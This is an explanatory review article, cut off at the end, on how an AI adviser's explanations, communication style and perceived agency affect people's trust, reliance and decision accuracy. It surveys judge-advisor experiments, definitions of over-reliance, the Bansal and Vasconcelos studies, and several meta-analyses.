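# How an AI teammate's explanations, way of communicating and perceived agency affect trust, reliance and decisions

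## How a person and an AI reach a decision together, and what is measured

An AI teammate is an AI system that contributes advice, messages or actions to a task it shares with one or more people. The simplest kind gives a doctor a second reading of a scan. Others hold a conversation, write part of a document or join a small team. Researchers call these arrangements human-AI decision-making or human-AI teaming. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, found 104 peer-reviewed studies with human participants from 2015 to 2025. Those studies most often examined team performance, followed by trust, and then the AI's explainability and transparency.

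An experiment has to observe trust, use and the final decision separately, because the effects people commonly expect may not occur. An explanation may not make people trust an AI more, trusting it more may not make them use it more, and using it more may not improve their decisions.

### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence comes from an experimental design called the judge-advisor system, which predates today's AI. Psychologists credit it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A person (the judge) looks at a case and commits to an answer, then sees an adviser's answer. The person then gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one, copy the advice or do neither. In studies of AI, the adviser is software. Because the experimenters know the correct answer, they can tell for each case whether the person's first answer,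 the AI's answer and the person's final answer were right.

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the person moved toward the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first answer to the final answer divided by the distance from the first answer to the advice. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a person who estimates 150, sees advice of 163 and revises to 155, for a weight of 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Averages commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3, so people tend to give their first opinion much more weight than the adviser's.

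The design isolates causes well but resembles working life rather poorly. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) reviews 143 studies of advice, most of them laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, participants do not choose whether to receive advice, the adviser is an anonymous stranger, the decision takes minutes, and only a small payment depends on it. An experiment that gives everyone advice cannot show who would have asked for it, which is a real gap when the adviser is a chatbot that people can choose whether to use.

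Some experiments show the AI's advice together with the case, but most ask for the person's own answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 asked for an answer before the advice and four showed the advice at once, with some studies doing both. Without a first answer, researchers cannot see whether a person changed their mind. Even with a first answer, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers cannot tell whether a person who already agreed with the AI is relying on it or simply holds the same view.

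### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Raees and Papangelis take their definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which was about autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is what the person then does, such as adopting the AI's answer or handing it work. Lee and See connected the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a system and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on, or finds that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect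 whether people rely on a system. A doctor can give an AI top marks on a questionnaire and still overrule it on the next patient because she trusts her own reading more.

People can also use a source of help they distrust, or avoid one they trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about where they turn for help. One said AI was terrible at maths but was the only option at two in the morning. Another had full confidence in the teaching assistants but avoided asking them, so as not to bother them. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the students were describing their own habits, which nobody logged. But the interviews do show that a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people do.

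Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Lee and See used the older and broader terms misuse and disuse, and gave examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in control while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

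That standard is demanding because someone who always follows an AI that is right 95 times in 100 over-relies five times, even though always following it may be sensible. Partly for this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish between the loss caused by following an AI too often or too seldom and the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

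Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the AI's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. These matter because trust can be correct on average and still be of no use in the individual case. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), each case has two possible answers, the AI is right in two thirds of cases, and people follow it in two thirds. At that same rate of reliance, people score 100% if they override exactly the AI's errors, but 33.3% if every override falls on a case where the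 AI was right.

### An accounting of joint decisions

A small formula keeps track of all this. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Let *a* be agreement with correct advice, the share of cases with right AI advice in which the person gives the AI's answer. Let *r* be error recovery, the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person still reaches the right answer. Then

joint accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

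The first term covers the cases where the AI was right and the person went along. The second covers the cases where the AI was wrong and the person got there anyway. The AI alone would score *p*, so the pair beats it when *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r* > *p*. Subtracting *p*·*a* from both sides leaves

(1 − *p*)·*r* > *p*·(1 − *a*)

A person and an AI together do better than the AI alone only if the person catches more of the AI's wrong answers than the number of correct answers they refuse.

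In an invented example, an AI answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. The person working with it accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Together they get 78 right, two fewer than the AI alone, because the person replaces eight right answers with wrong ones and corrects only six errors. If the person had corrected nine errors, the pair would have got 81 right. It is harder for the pair to outperform a more accurate AI. If the AI gets 95 right, a person who corrects all five errors but replaces six right answers with wrong ones still leaves the pair with a lower score than the AI alone.

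Now suppose a designer adds a persuasive explanation to every answer. People accept more of the right advice, so *a* rises from 80% to 90%. They also accept more of the wrong advice, so *r* falls from 50% to 30%. These numbers are again invented.

| AI right in | Joint score before | Joint score after |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 cases | 72 + 5 = 77 | 81 + 3 = 84 |
| 60 of 100 cases | 48 + 20 = 68 | 54 + 12 = 66 |

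The same explanation, with the same effect on people, leads to seven more correct decisions with the strong AI and two fewer with the weak one. For these particular shifts, the number of correct decisions stays the same if the AI is right two thirds of the time. Whether an experiment finds that an explanation "improves decisions" therefore depends on the accuracy of its AI, which many experimenters choose themselves.

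The table also shows why the choice of comparison matters. The explanation helps users of the strong AI, but they still score below the 90 that the AI would get alone. It lowers the scores of people using the weak AI, though they still beat that AI's 60. The formula also leaves out the person's unaided accuracy. Complementary performance means a joint result better than either the person or the AI achieves alone, so a study has to measure the person alone as well.

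Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved general conditions of this kind and checked them against seven sets of clinical decisions, in all of which the doctor answered first. Doctor and AI together beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three of the seven sets. In one of the other four, radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI caught 203 of its errors but rejected 249 of its correct answers, and joint accuracy was 77%, against 80% for the AI alone. In one of the three successes, endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions with a working AI tool caught 1,199 errors and rejected 424 correct answers, and joint accuracy was 80%, against 73% for the AI alone.

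The radiologists were better than the endoscopists at spotting their AI's mistakes, recovering from 66% of them compared with 42%. But the radiologists also rejected one in five of their AI's right answers, while the endoscopists rejected about one in eighteen. The endoscopists also had more AI errors to catch.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less likely to correct it. Their counts fit at least as well with the explanation that doctors readily overruled the AI, but often when it was right. In all four studies where doctor and AI together failed to beat the AI alone, doctors who started out wrong kept their answer despite correct advice about six to eleven times as often as doctors who started out right switched after wrong advice.

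Both *a* and *r* need to be interpreted with care. A high *a* does not show that the AI persuaded anyone, since it includes people who had the right answer from the start. And when there are more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people adopted the AI's suggestions on 122 low-confidence items 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer in only 28.9% of cases.

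### What the experimenters change

Experiments on AI teammates mostly keep the AI's advice the same and vary what accompanies it. Some vary the explanation strategy, which is what the AI adds to its answer, such as highlighted evidence, written reasons, probabilities or questions. For example, a weather app that gives a 70% chance of rain uses a different strategy from one that shows a picture of a cloud.

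Communication structure covers who speaks first, who may start an exchange, whether messages go one way or both ways, and what they are about. For example, a car's navigation system announces a new route without being asked, while a search engine returns results only after someone enters a query.

Perceived agency is the extent to which people believe an AI can think, plan and intend, whether or not it can. For example, one person watching a robot vacuum cleaner bump along a sofa says that it wants to get underneath, while another sees a motor and a contact sensor. They perceive different levels of agency in the same machine. The first person's response is an example of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human.

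An AI teammate's explanations, way of communicating and perceived agency are hard to vary one at a time. For example, a chatbot that says "I checked this twice and I'm still unsure" offers a kind of explanation, opens something like a conversation and sounds more like a person. If people then follow its advice less, any of the three could be the cause.

### Agency and experience

People can credit a thing with thought without crediting it with feeling. The evidence that these are two separate perceptions comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The questions covered 18 mental capacities.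 Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose scores rise and fall together.

The capacities fell into two groups, Experience and Agency. Experience, the larger group, held 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency held the other seven (self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotion, planning, communication and thought) and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death, and the more experience they saw, the more it would have pained them to harm it.

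Perceived experience is how far people credit an AI with feelings and consciousness. A study that asks only whether an AI seems "humanlike" mixes it with perceived agency. The distinction is useful when an AI gives advice, because an adviser's ability to think and plan affects how good its answer is, while its capacity for joy has no obvious connection to the answer's quality.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) challenged the two-part scheme in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They repeated the 2007 survey and got the same two dimensions, but objected that the method shows how people compare beings with one another, which may differ from how people think the parts of a mind fit together. So they had participants rate a single being, in the first two studies a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, which they called body (hunger, pain,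 tiredness), heart (pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, working towards a goal). Of the old agency items, memory, communication and goals joined the mind group, while self-restraint and moral judgement joined the heart group.

This disagreement matters for experiments on AI teammates, which usually ask about one AI and seldom ask people to rank it against other beings, such as a frog or God. A single "agency" score for a chatbot may average a belief that it can remember and plan with a belief that it knows right from wrong, though a person could easily hold the first belief without the second.

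### How unevenly studies measure the outcomes

Definitions of over-reliance also differ, and this disagreement changes the published numbers. Raees and Papangelis grouped their 22 studies under three views. The traditional view uses only the AI's advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view, which dates from 2023, counts only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was correct, but not both. The dominance view labels every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence did good or harm. If someone starts out wrong, sees correct advice and switches to it, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in the appropriateness view, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

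Raees and Papangelis themselves define over-reliance in two different ways. In the body of their review, it means accepting incorrect advice. In the appendix, it is the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. The knee-scan counts from Campagner and colleagues show how much results can differ between such definitions.

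| What counts as over-reliance | Knee-scan readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong, out of all cases where the AI was wrong | 103 of 306 | 34% |
| Right first answer abandoned, out of cases where the doctor began right and the AI was wrong | 21 of 223 | 9% |
| Right first answer abandoned, out of all cases where doctor and AI first disagreed | 21 of 507 | 4% |

Both figures come from the same doctors reading the same scans. One paper could report 34% and another 4% for identical behaviour, and a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that one group was eight times as gullible.

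Studies also differ in which outcomes they report. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice. Measuring over-reliance alone can be misleading, because an interface that made people reject all advice would reduce over-reliance to zero, while the correct advice they rejected would go uncounted. Measures of trust varied too. Five studies used a questionnaire on trust in automation and four used a rating of perceived trust, and Raees and Papangelis warn that neither kind of score shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

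Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, which lets the experimenter decide when the advice will be wrong. Nearly all the measures assume a question with a known answer and advice that a person either accepts or rejects. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no single correct version. Someone who asks a language model for a draft, keeps two paragraphs, rewrites a third and deletes the rest has relied on it to some degree, but these rates cannot measure how much.

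## Early experiments on explanations and agreement with wrong advice

Around 2020, many researchers expected explanations to help people judge an AI's advice, so that they would accept it when the reasons made sense and doubt it when they didn't. Several experiments seemed to support this. People who received advice with explanations decided more accurately than people who worked alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues argued in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021, first posted in 2020) that those experiments, as designed, could not show whether explanations helped people catch an AI's mistakes.

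### Why explanations had seemed to help

Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier results and concluded that in all eight, the AI would have done better alone than with a person making the final decision. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In another, on judging the nutritional content of food, the figures were 46%, 74% and 75%.

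The accounting formula implies that when an AI is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the hotel experiment, a participant could have scored 87% by always following the AI, without reading any reviews.

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, some participants saw the AI's verdict with random highlighting in place of a real explanation. Random highlighting carries no information about whether the AI is right, yet in the ranking that Guo and colleagues report from that experiment, these participants accepted the AI's verdicts more often and decided more accurately than people who saw the verdict alone. Guo and colleagues also calculated that following the AI every time would have been more accurate than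 the participants were in every condition they examined, and that even an ideal judge would have gained very little by consulting the participants' own opinions.

### An AI no better than the people it advised

Bansal and colleagues therefore wanted an AI that people would gain nothing by following blindly. They first measured how well online workers did on three tasks without help, then chose questions on which the AI would score about the same. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews, of beers in one and books in the other, were mostly positive or mostly negative. The third used multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI, a language model of the time called RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions.

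The researchers recruited 1,626 workers, about 100 in each condition, and paid them for every correct answer. On the reviews, workers earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying an AI that scored 84%. They also learned after each question whether they had been right.

One group worked alone. Everyone else saw a recommendation from an AI assistant called Marvin and a percentage showing how confident it was. Some participants saw only this, while others also saw reasons for the recommended answer or for the AI's top two answers. In the last condition, which Bansal and colleagues called adaptive explanation, participants saw reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not. The researchers hoped that seeing reasons for a second answer would make people think harder when the AI was most likely to be wrong.

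On the reviews, the reasons were highlights on the words that had weighed most in the AI's verdict. Software picked the words, but in one further condition a researcher picked them instead, in case the software's choices were simply poor. No software of the time could write usable reasons for LSAT answers, so a researcher shortened explanations from a preparation book and composed arguments in the same style for the wrong options. Whenever the AI was wrong on an LSAT question, then, the participant read a competent human argument for a wrong answer. (Language models now write such reasons themselves, and a 2026 experiment returned to LSAT questions.)

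*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists the participants' approximate average scores. The table shows them next to the AI's.

| Who decided | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| People with advice and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
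| The same, plus reasons for the AI's answer | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| The same, plus reasons for the top two answers | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same, plus adaptive reasons from software | 88% | 92% | not tested |
| The same, plus adaptive reasons from a researcher | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

Every group with advice did better than both the people working alone and the AI alone, a complementary performance that none of the eight earlier results had shown. But explanations made no measurable contribution to it. The average with each explanation was within 1.5 points of the average with the confidence figure, and none of the differences Bansal and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

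When the AI was right, explanations led people to accept its answer more often, which made them more accurate. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations also led people to accept wrong answers more often, which made them less accurate. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, which is why the averages were flat.

The book reviews were an exception, because giving reasons for the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing the confidence figure, even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly obvious to people, so participants soon learned to discount its advice. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Among those whose comments were analysed, 30% in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the LSAT task. One participant in the book task reported giving up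 on Marvin's advice after two wrong answers. The explanation is a reasonable guess made after the fact, and it implies that how much people agree with wrong advice depends partly on how obvious the AI's errors are.

Highlighting words could also add little because participants who looked at the AI's confidence percentage already knew where most of its errors were. In each set, the AI got one wrong of the 25 reviews on which it was more confident, and seven wrong of the other 25.

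Adaptive explanations changed behaviour as intended. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less than people who always saw only reasons for its answer. Their final decisions were no better, possibly because someone who doubts an LSAT answer still has three others to choose from. The AI also made a few errors with high confidence, and it gave one-sided explanations for these, although a counter-argument would have been most useful there.

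People still rated the AI's help as more useful when it came with explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a researcher's adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on books, and 63% and 45% on the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues ran no significance tests on these ratings, and usefulness is not quite the same as trust. But a company that judged the explanations by user ratings would have concluded that they worked.

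In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) also found no clear benefit from explanations. They compared people working alone, people given an AI's prediction, and people given both a prediction and an explanation. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income, and the explanations were short rules. Predictions tended to help, but adding the rules made no consistent difference. According to Schemmer and colleagues' figures, average accuracy fell from 64% to 60% on reoffending when people also saw the rules, and rose from 70% to 73% on income. Participants followed correct predictions somewhat more often than incorrect ones, and explanations did not significantly change that, so Alufaisan and Marusich did not find the pattern that made Bansal's experiment well known.

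### The cost of checking

By 2022, researchers commonly said that explanations leave over-reliance unchanged or make it worse. Some blamed human nature, saying that people dislike mental effort and anchor on the first answer they see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues disagreed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (posted in 2022, published in 2023). They argued that people choose, not necessarily consciously, whether checking an AI is worth the effort, and that the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much effort as the task itself.

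On their account a person has three options: do the task alone, check the AI's answer with the help of its explanation, or just follow the AI. Each has a cost in effort and a benefit in correct answers, and people tend towards whichever seems the best bargain. Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but it is easier to see what follows from a little algebra. Let *b* be what a correct answer is worth to the person and *p* the AI's accuracy. Let *d* be the effort of doing the task and *c* the effort of checking the AI's answer. Assume for simplicity that doing and checking always lead to the right answer, and that following costs no effort. Then the options are worth

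- doing the task: *b* − *d*
- checking the AI: *b* − *c*
- following the AI: *p*·*b*

Checking is better than doing the task only if *c* is smaller than *d*. The account's central prediction is therefore that an explanation cuts over-reliance only if it makes checking take less effort than doing the task oneself. For checking to be better than following the advice, *c* must also be smaller than (1 − *p*)·*b*, the value of the errors that a check would catch.

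Suppose the AI gives an answer without an explanation and the only way to check it is to do the task, so that *c* equals *d*. If the task is easy, people do it themselves, so there is no over-reliance for an explanation to reduce. If the task is hard, they follow the AI. An explanation can change that only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort, given the errors it would avoid. If using the explanation to check the answer takes as much effort as doing the task, people still follow the AI.

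This would also mean that people check less as AI systems improve, unless more is at stake. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, checking an AI that is right 80% of the time gains at most 10 cents per answer on average. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking gains at most 2.5 cents.

### Five studies with mazes

To test the account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because they could control how difficult the task was. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted in the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

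The researchers tried to keep trust from playing a role. They gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions", and after a training phase stopped telling participants whether their answers were right. Everyone received $4 regardless of their answers, except where a study tested a bonus. Marvin's partners, by contrast, earned money for each correct answer and saw their result every time.

Study 1, with 340 participants, varied the size of the maze. People who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted route made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in hard ones (50 by 50). It also increased accuracy in the hard mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

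The researchers had registered a prediction that the highlighted route would help in medium mazes too, but they found no clear benefit. They later suggested that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be right, and the estimate was imprecise enough that they could have missed a modest benefit. But their account gives no way to tell in advance how hard a maze must be for the highlighted route to help, which makes a failed prediction like this easy to explain away.

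In Study 2, the researchers made the explanation harder to use. They showed another 170 people the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze, and compared them with the people from Study 1 who had seen the highlighted line. The written directions contained the same route, but people who had to follow them accepted more wrong exits in both medium and hard mazes, and no fewer than people who had seen no explanation. An explanation can therefore be complete and accurate but useless as a check if it takes too much work to use.

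Study 3 instead made errors as obvious as possible. In one version the highlighted line stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit. However, only 15 people saw it, and it may not have been an explanation in the ordinary sense, because software that can mark exactly where its route becomes impossible could use that information to find a better one. The study does show that people will reject an AI's answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong, so there is no fixed minimum of over-reliance.

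Study 4 varied the reward. Its 114 participants were given only hard mazes and received one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was higher. The highlighted route again reduced over-reliance, a useful replication because Studies 2 and 3 had reused most of their participants from earlier studies. The total of 731 people over five studies counts each person once.

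Study 5 measured how much its 76 participants valued explanations. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits, at first 50. The offer for the option with an explanation went down each time they chose it and up each time they refused it. After five choices, it had moved towards the point where the person found the two options equally attractive. The study valued the explanation at the difference between this final offer and 100 credits, which was 30 credits for someone who ended at 70.

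People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in the medium mazes, but the differences were in the direction the account predicts.

The price shows that people value an explanation that saves them work, but not how they use it. In Study 1, the highlighted route did not detectably reduce over-reliance in medium mazes, yet people in Study 5 were willing to pay for it in mazes of that size. Some may have been paying for the comfort of seeing a route rather than for help checking it.

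Vasconcelos and colleagues used their account to reinterpret Bansal's results, suggesting that judging a review is so easy that an explanation saves no effort, and that the written arguments for LSAT answers were too hard to check. This could well explain why explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in those tasks, but not why they increased it. If an explanation isn't worth using, people should ignore it, as the people given written directions did. But an argument for a wrong LSAT answer can be persuasive in a way that a list of left and right turns can't. Bansal's participants were more inclined to accept wrong answers when they saw reasons for them, so it seems the reasons persuaded people as well as taking effort to check.

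Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because anyone can confirm a route to the exit by following it step by step, without knowing how the AI works. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI's verdict, but they don't establish that the verdict is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their result is best taken as showing that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify, which many explanations in real use do not.

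### Relying too often, or on the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues (2024) present a decision-theoretic framework that distinguishes relying on an AI too often from relying on it in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as how often the person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's, since reliance has no meaning when the two agree. They then imagine an ideal judge who sees everything the person sees, knows how likely each side is to be right, and always makes the better choice given those probabilities. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. The ideal judge's gain over this baseline is the most that working together could add.

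Another ideal judge must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but can choose in which cases. The reliance loss is the gap between the unrestricted judge and this restricted one, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted judge and the real person, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They give the same correct answer to 60 questions and disagree on the other 40, where each is right 20 times. Always following either one would score 80 points, while a judge who could always tell which was right would score 100, or 20 more. If the person sides with the AI in 24 of the disagreements, correctly in 14 and wrongly in 10, the final score is 84. A perfect judge who had to side with the AI 24 times would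 score 96. The person has therefore gained 4 of the 20 available points, missed 4 by following the AI too often, and missed 12 by following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied this to Bansal's LSAT data. They confirmed that people and AI together had done better than either alone, but found that the teams had captured only a small part of the possible gain. People relied on the AI more than the ideal judge would have, but this caused little of the loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

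Bansal and colleagues had stressed that explanations increased blind agreement. If Guo and colleagues are right, making people more sceptical of the AI across the board, as that finding might suggest, would have improved their scores very little. When a person and an AI are about equally accurate, each is right about equally often when they disagree, so siding with the AI a little more or less often, regardless of the case, hardly changes the score. People needed help seeing which answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should describe when the AI tends to be right, and not only how it reached its answer. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, telling people the AI's overall accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them highlighted words, with a similar reliance loss.

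The size of these losses is uncertain. The method requires the answers each person would have given without advice, but Bansal's participants saw the advice together with the question, so those answers have to come from another source. The main calculation also assumes that the ideal judge knows how each question turned out, which sets the bar too high. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less demanding standard and reached the same conclusions. They also note that the two losses are hard to treat separately in practice, since a change meant to reduce one will probably affect the other.

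### The pooled evidence

Experiments differ in task, AI and participants, so researchers have also combined them in meta-analyses, which average results across studies. The usual unit is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Schemmer and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2022 and found nine articles with the data they needed. People who received advice with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.59, but the advice alone could account for that difference. Comparing people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's answer isolates the effect of the explanations. That difference was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with a slight harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

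The estimate of 0.07 is based on 11 comparisons with 999 observations in total. Some of the comparisons are very small. The largest benefit came from an experiment on insulin doses with 15 people in one group and 8 in the other. Bansal's experiment, which had hundreds of participants, is not among the 11 because Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as an explanation, and by that definition every advised group in the experiment received an explanation. However, those groups supply 14 of the 33 comparisons with unaided people.

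The individual experiments behind the average also had different results for over-reliance. In the insulin experiment, people followed the AI more when it gave explanations, whether its advice was right or wrong. In an experiment on toxic comments, explanations did not affect how often people followed the AI. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs. They found that showing similar examples helped people notice the AI's errors better than stating a rule did, but participants preferred the rules and trusted them more.

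Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected a much larger set of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 results. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat the person alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The first figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the second.

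They then looked for features of the experiments that went with better or worse results. Neither giving an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Which partner performed better alone mattered most. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI outperformed people. Combinations also did worse when people chose between fixed options than when they created something, such as a text or an image.

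One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera and colleagues, used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks, with the same interface and participant pool for both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. That fits the discrimination losses in Bansal's LSAT data, where people working alone got only 58% right.

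Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They compared experiments that had explanations with separate experiments that did not, and these differed in many other ways. They also grouped all explanations together, so a highlighted route through a maze and a misleading argument for an LSAT answer would both count as "explanation". If some explanations help and others do harm, the average effect can be close to zero. They suspect that explanations work differently with different types of AI, but had too few studies to test this. They analysed overall performance, so opposite changes in agreement with right and wrong advice, like those Bansal found, would not show up.

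*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to their analysis, calls for experiments that let people learn to work with an AI and test how they learn. Bansal's participants seemed to learn from seeing the result after each question, and some changed their strategy because of it. Without such feedback, people have less chance to discover which explanations to distrust.

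*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the newest meta-analysis on explainable AI (XAI). It covers 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis. Its comparison isolating the effect of explanations includes 7,706 participants, while theirs had 999 observations. Haag finds that, on average, adding explanations to the AI's advice improves performance slightly. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

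Haag also compared three forms of explanation: those that show which features of a case mattered, those that give similar examples, and those that show what would have to change for the AI to answer differently. The form made no significant difference. This is unsurprising if the effort of checking is what matters, because the same form can take much more effort to check in one task than in another. Highlighting lets people spot a wrong turn in a maze almost at once, but with a beer review they still have to judge the whole text.

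## Reasons written by language models, in picture puzzles and in logic questions

Bansal and colleagues had to write the AI's arguments for their LSAT questions themselves. A language model can now argue fluently for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how such arguments affect people's decisions on picture puzzles and LSAT questions. They first posted it in April 2026 as "The Persuasion Paradox". The November version has a new title and makes the more cautious claim that the most useful kind of support depends on the task.

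### Three looks at the same puzzle

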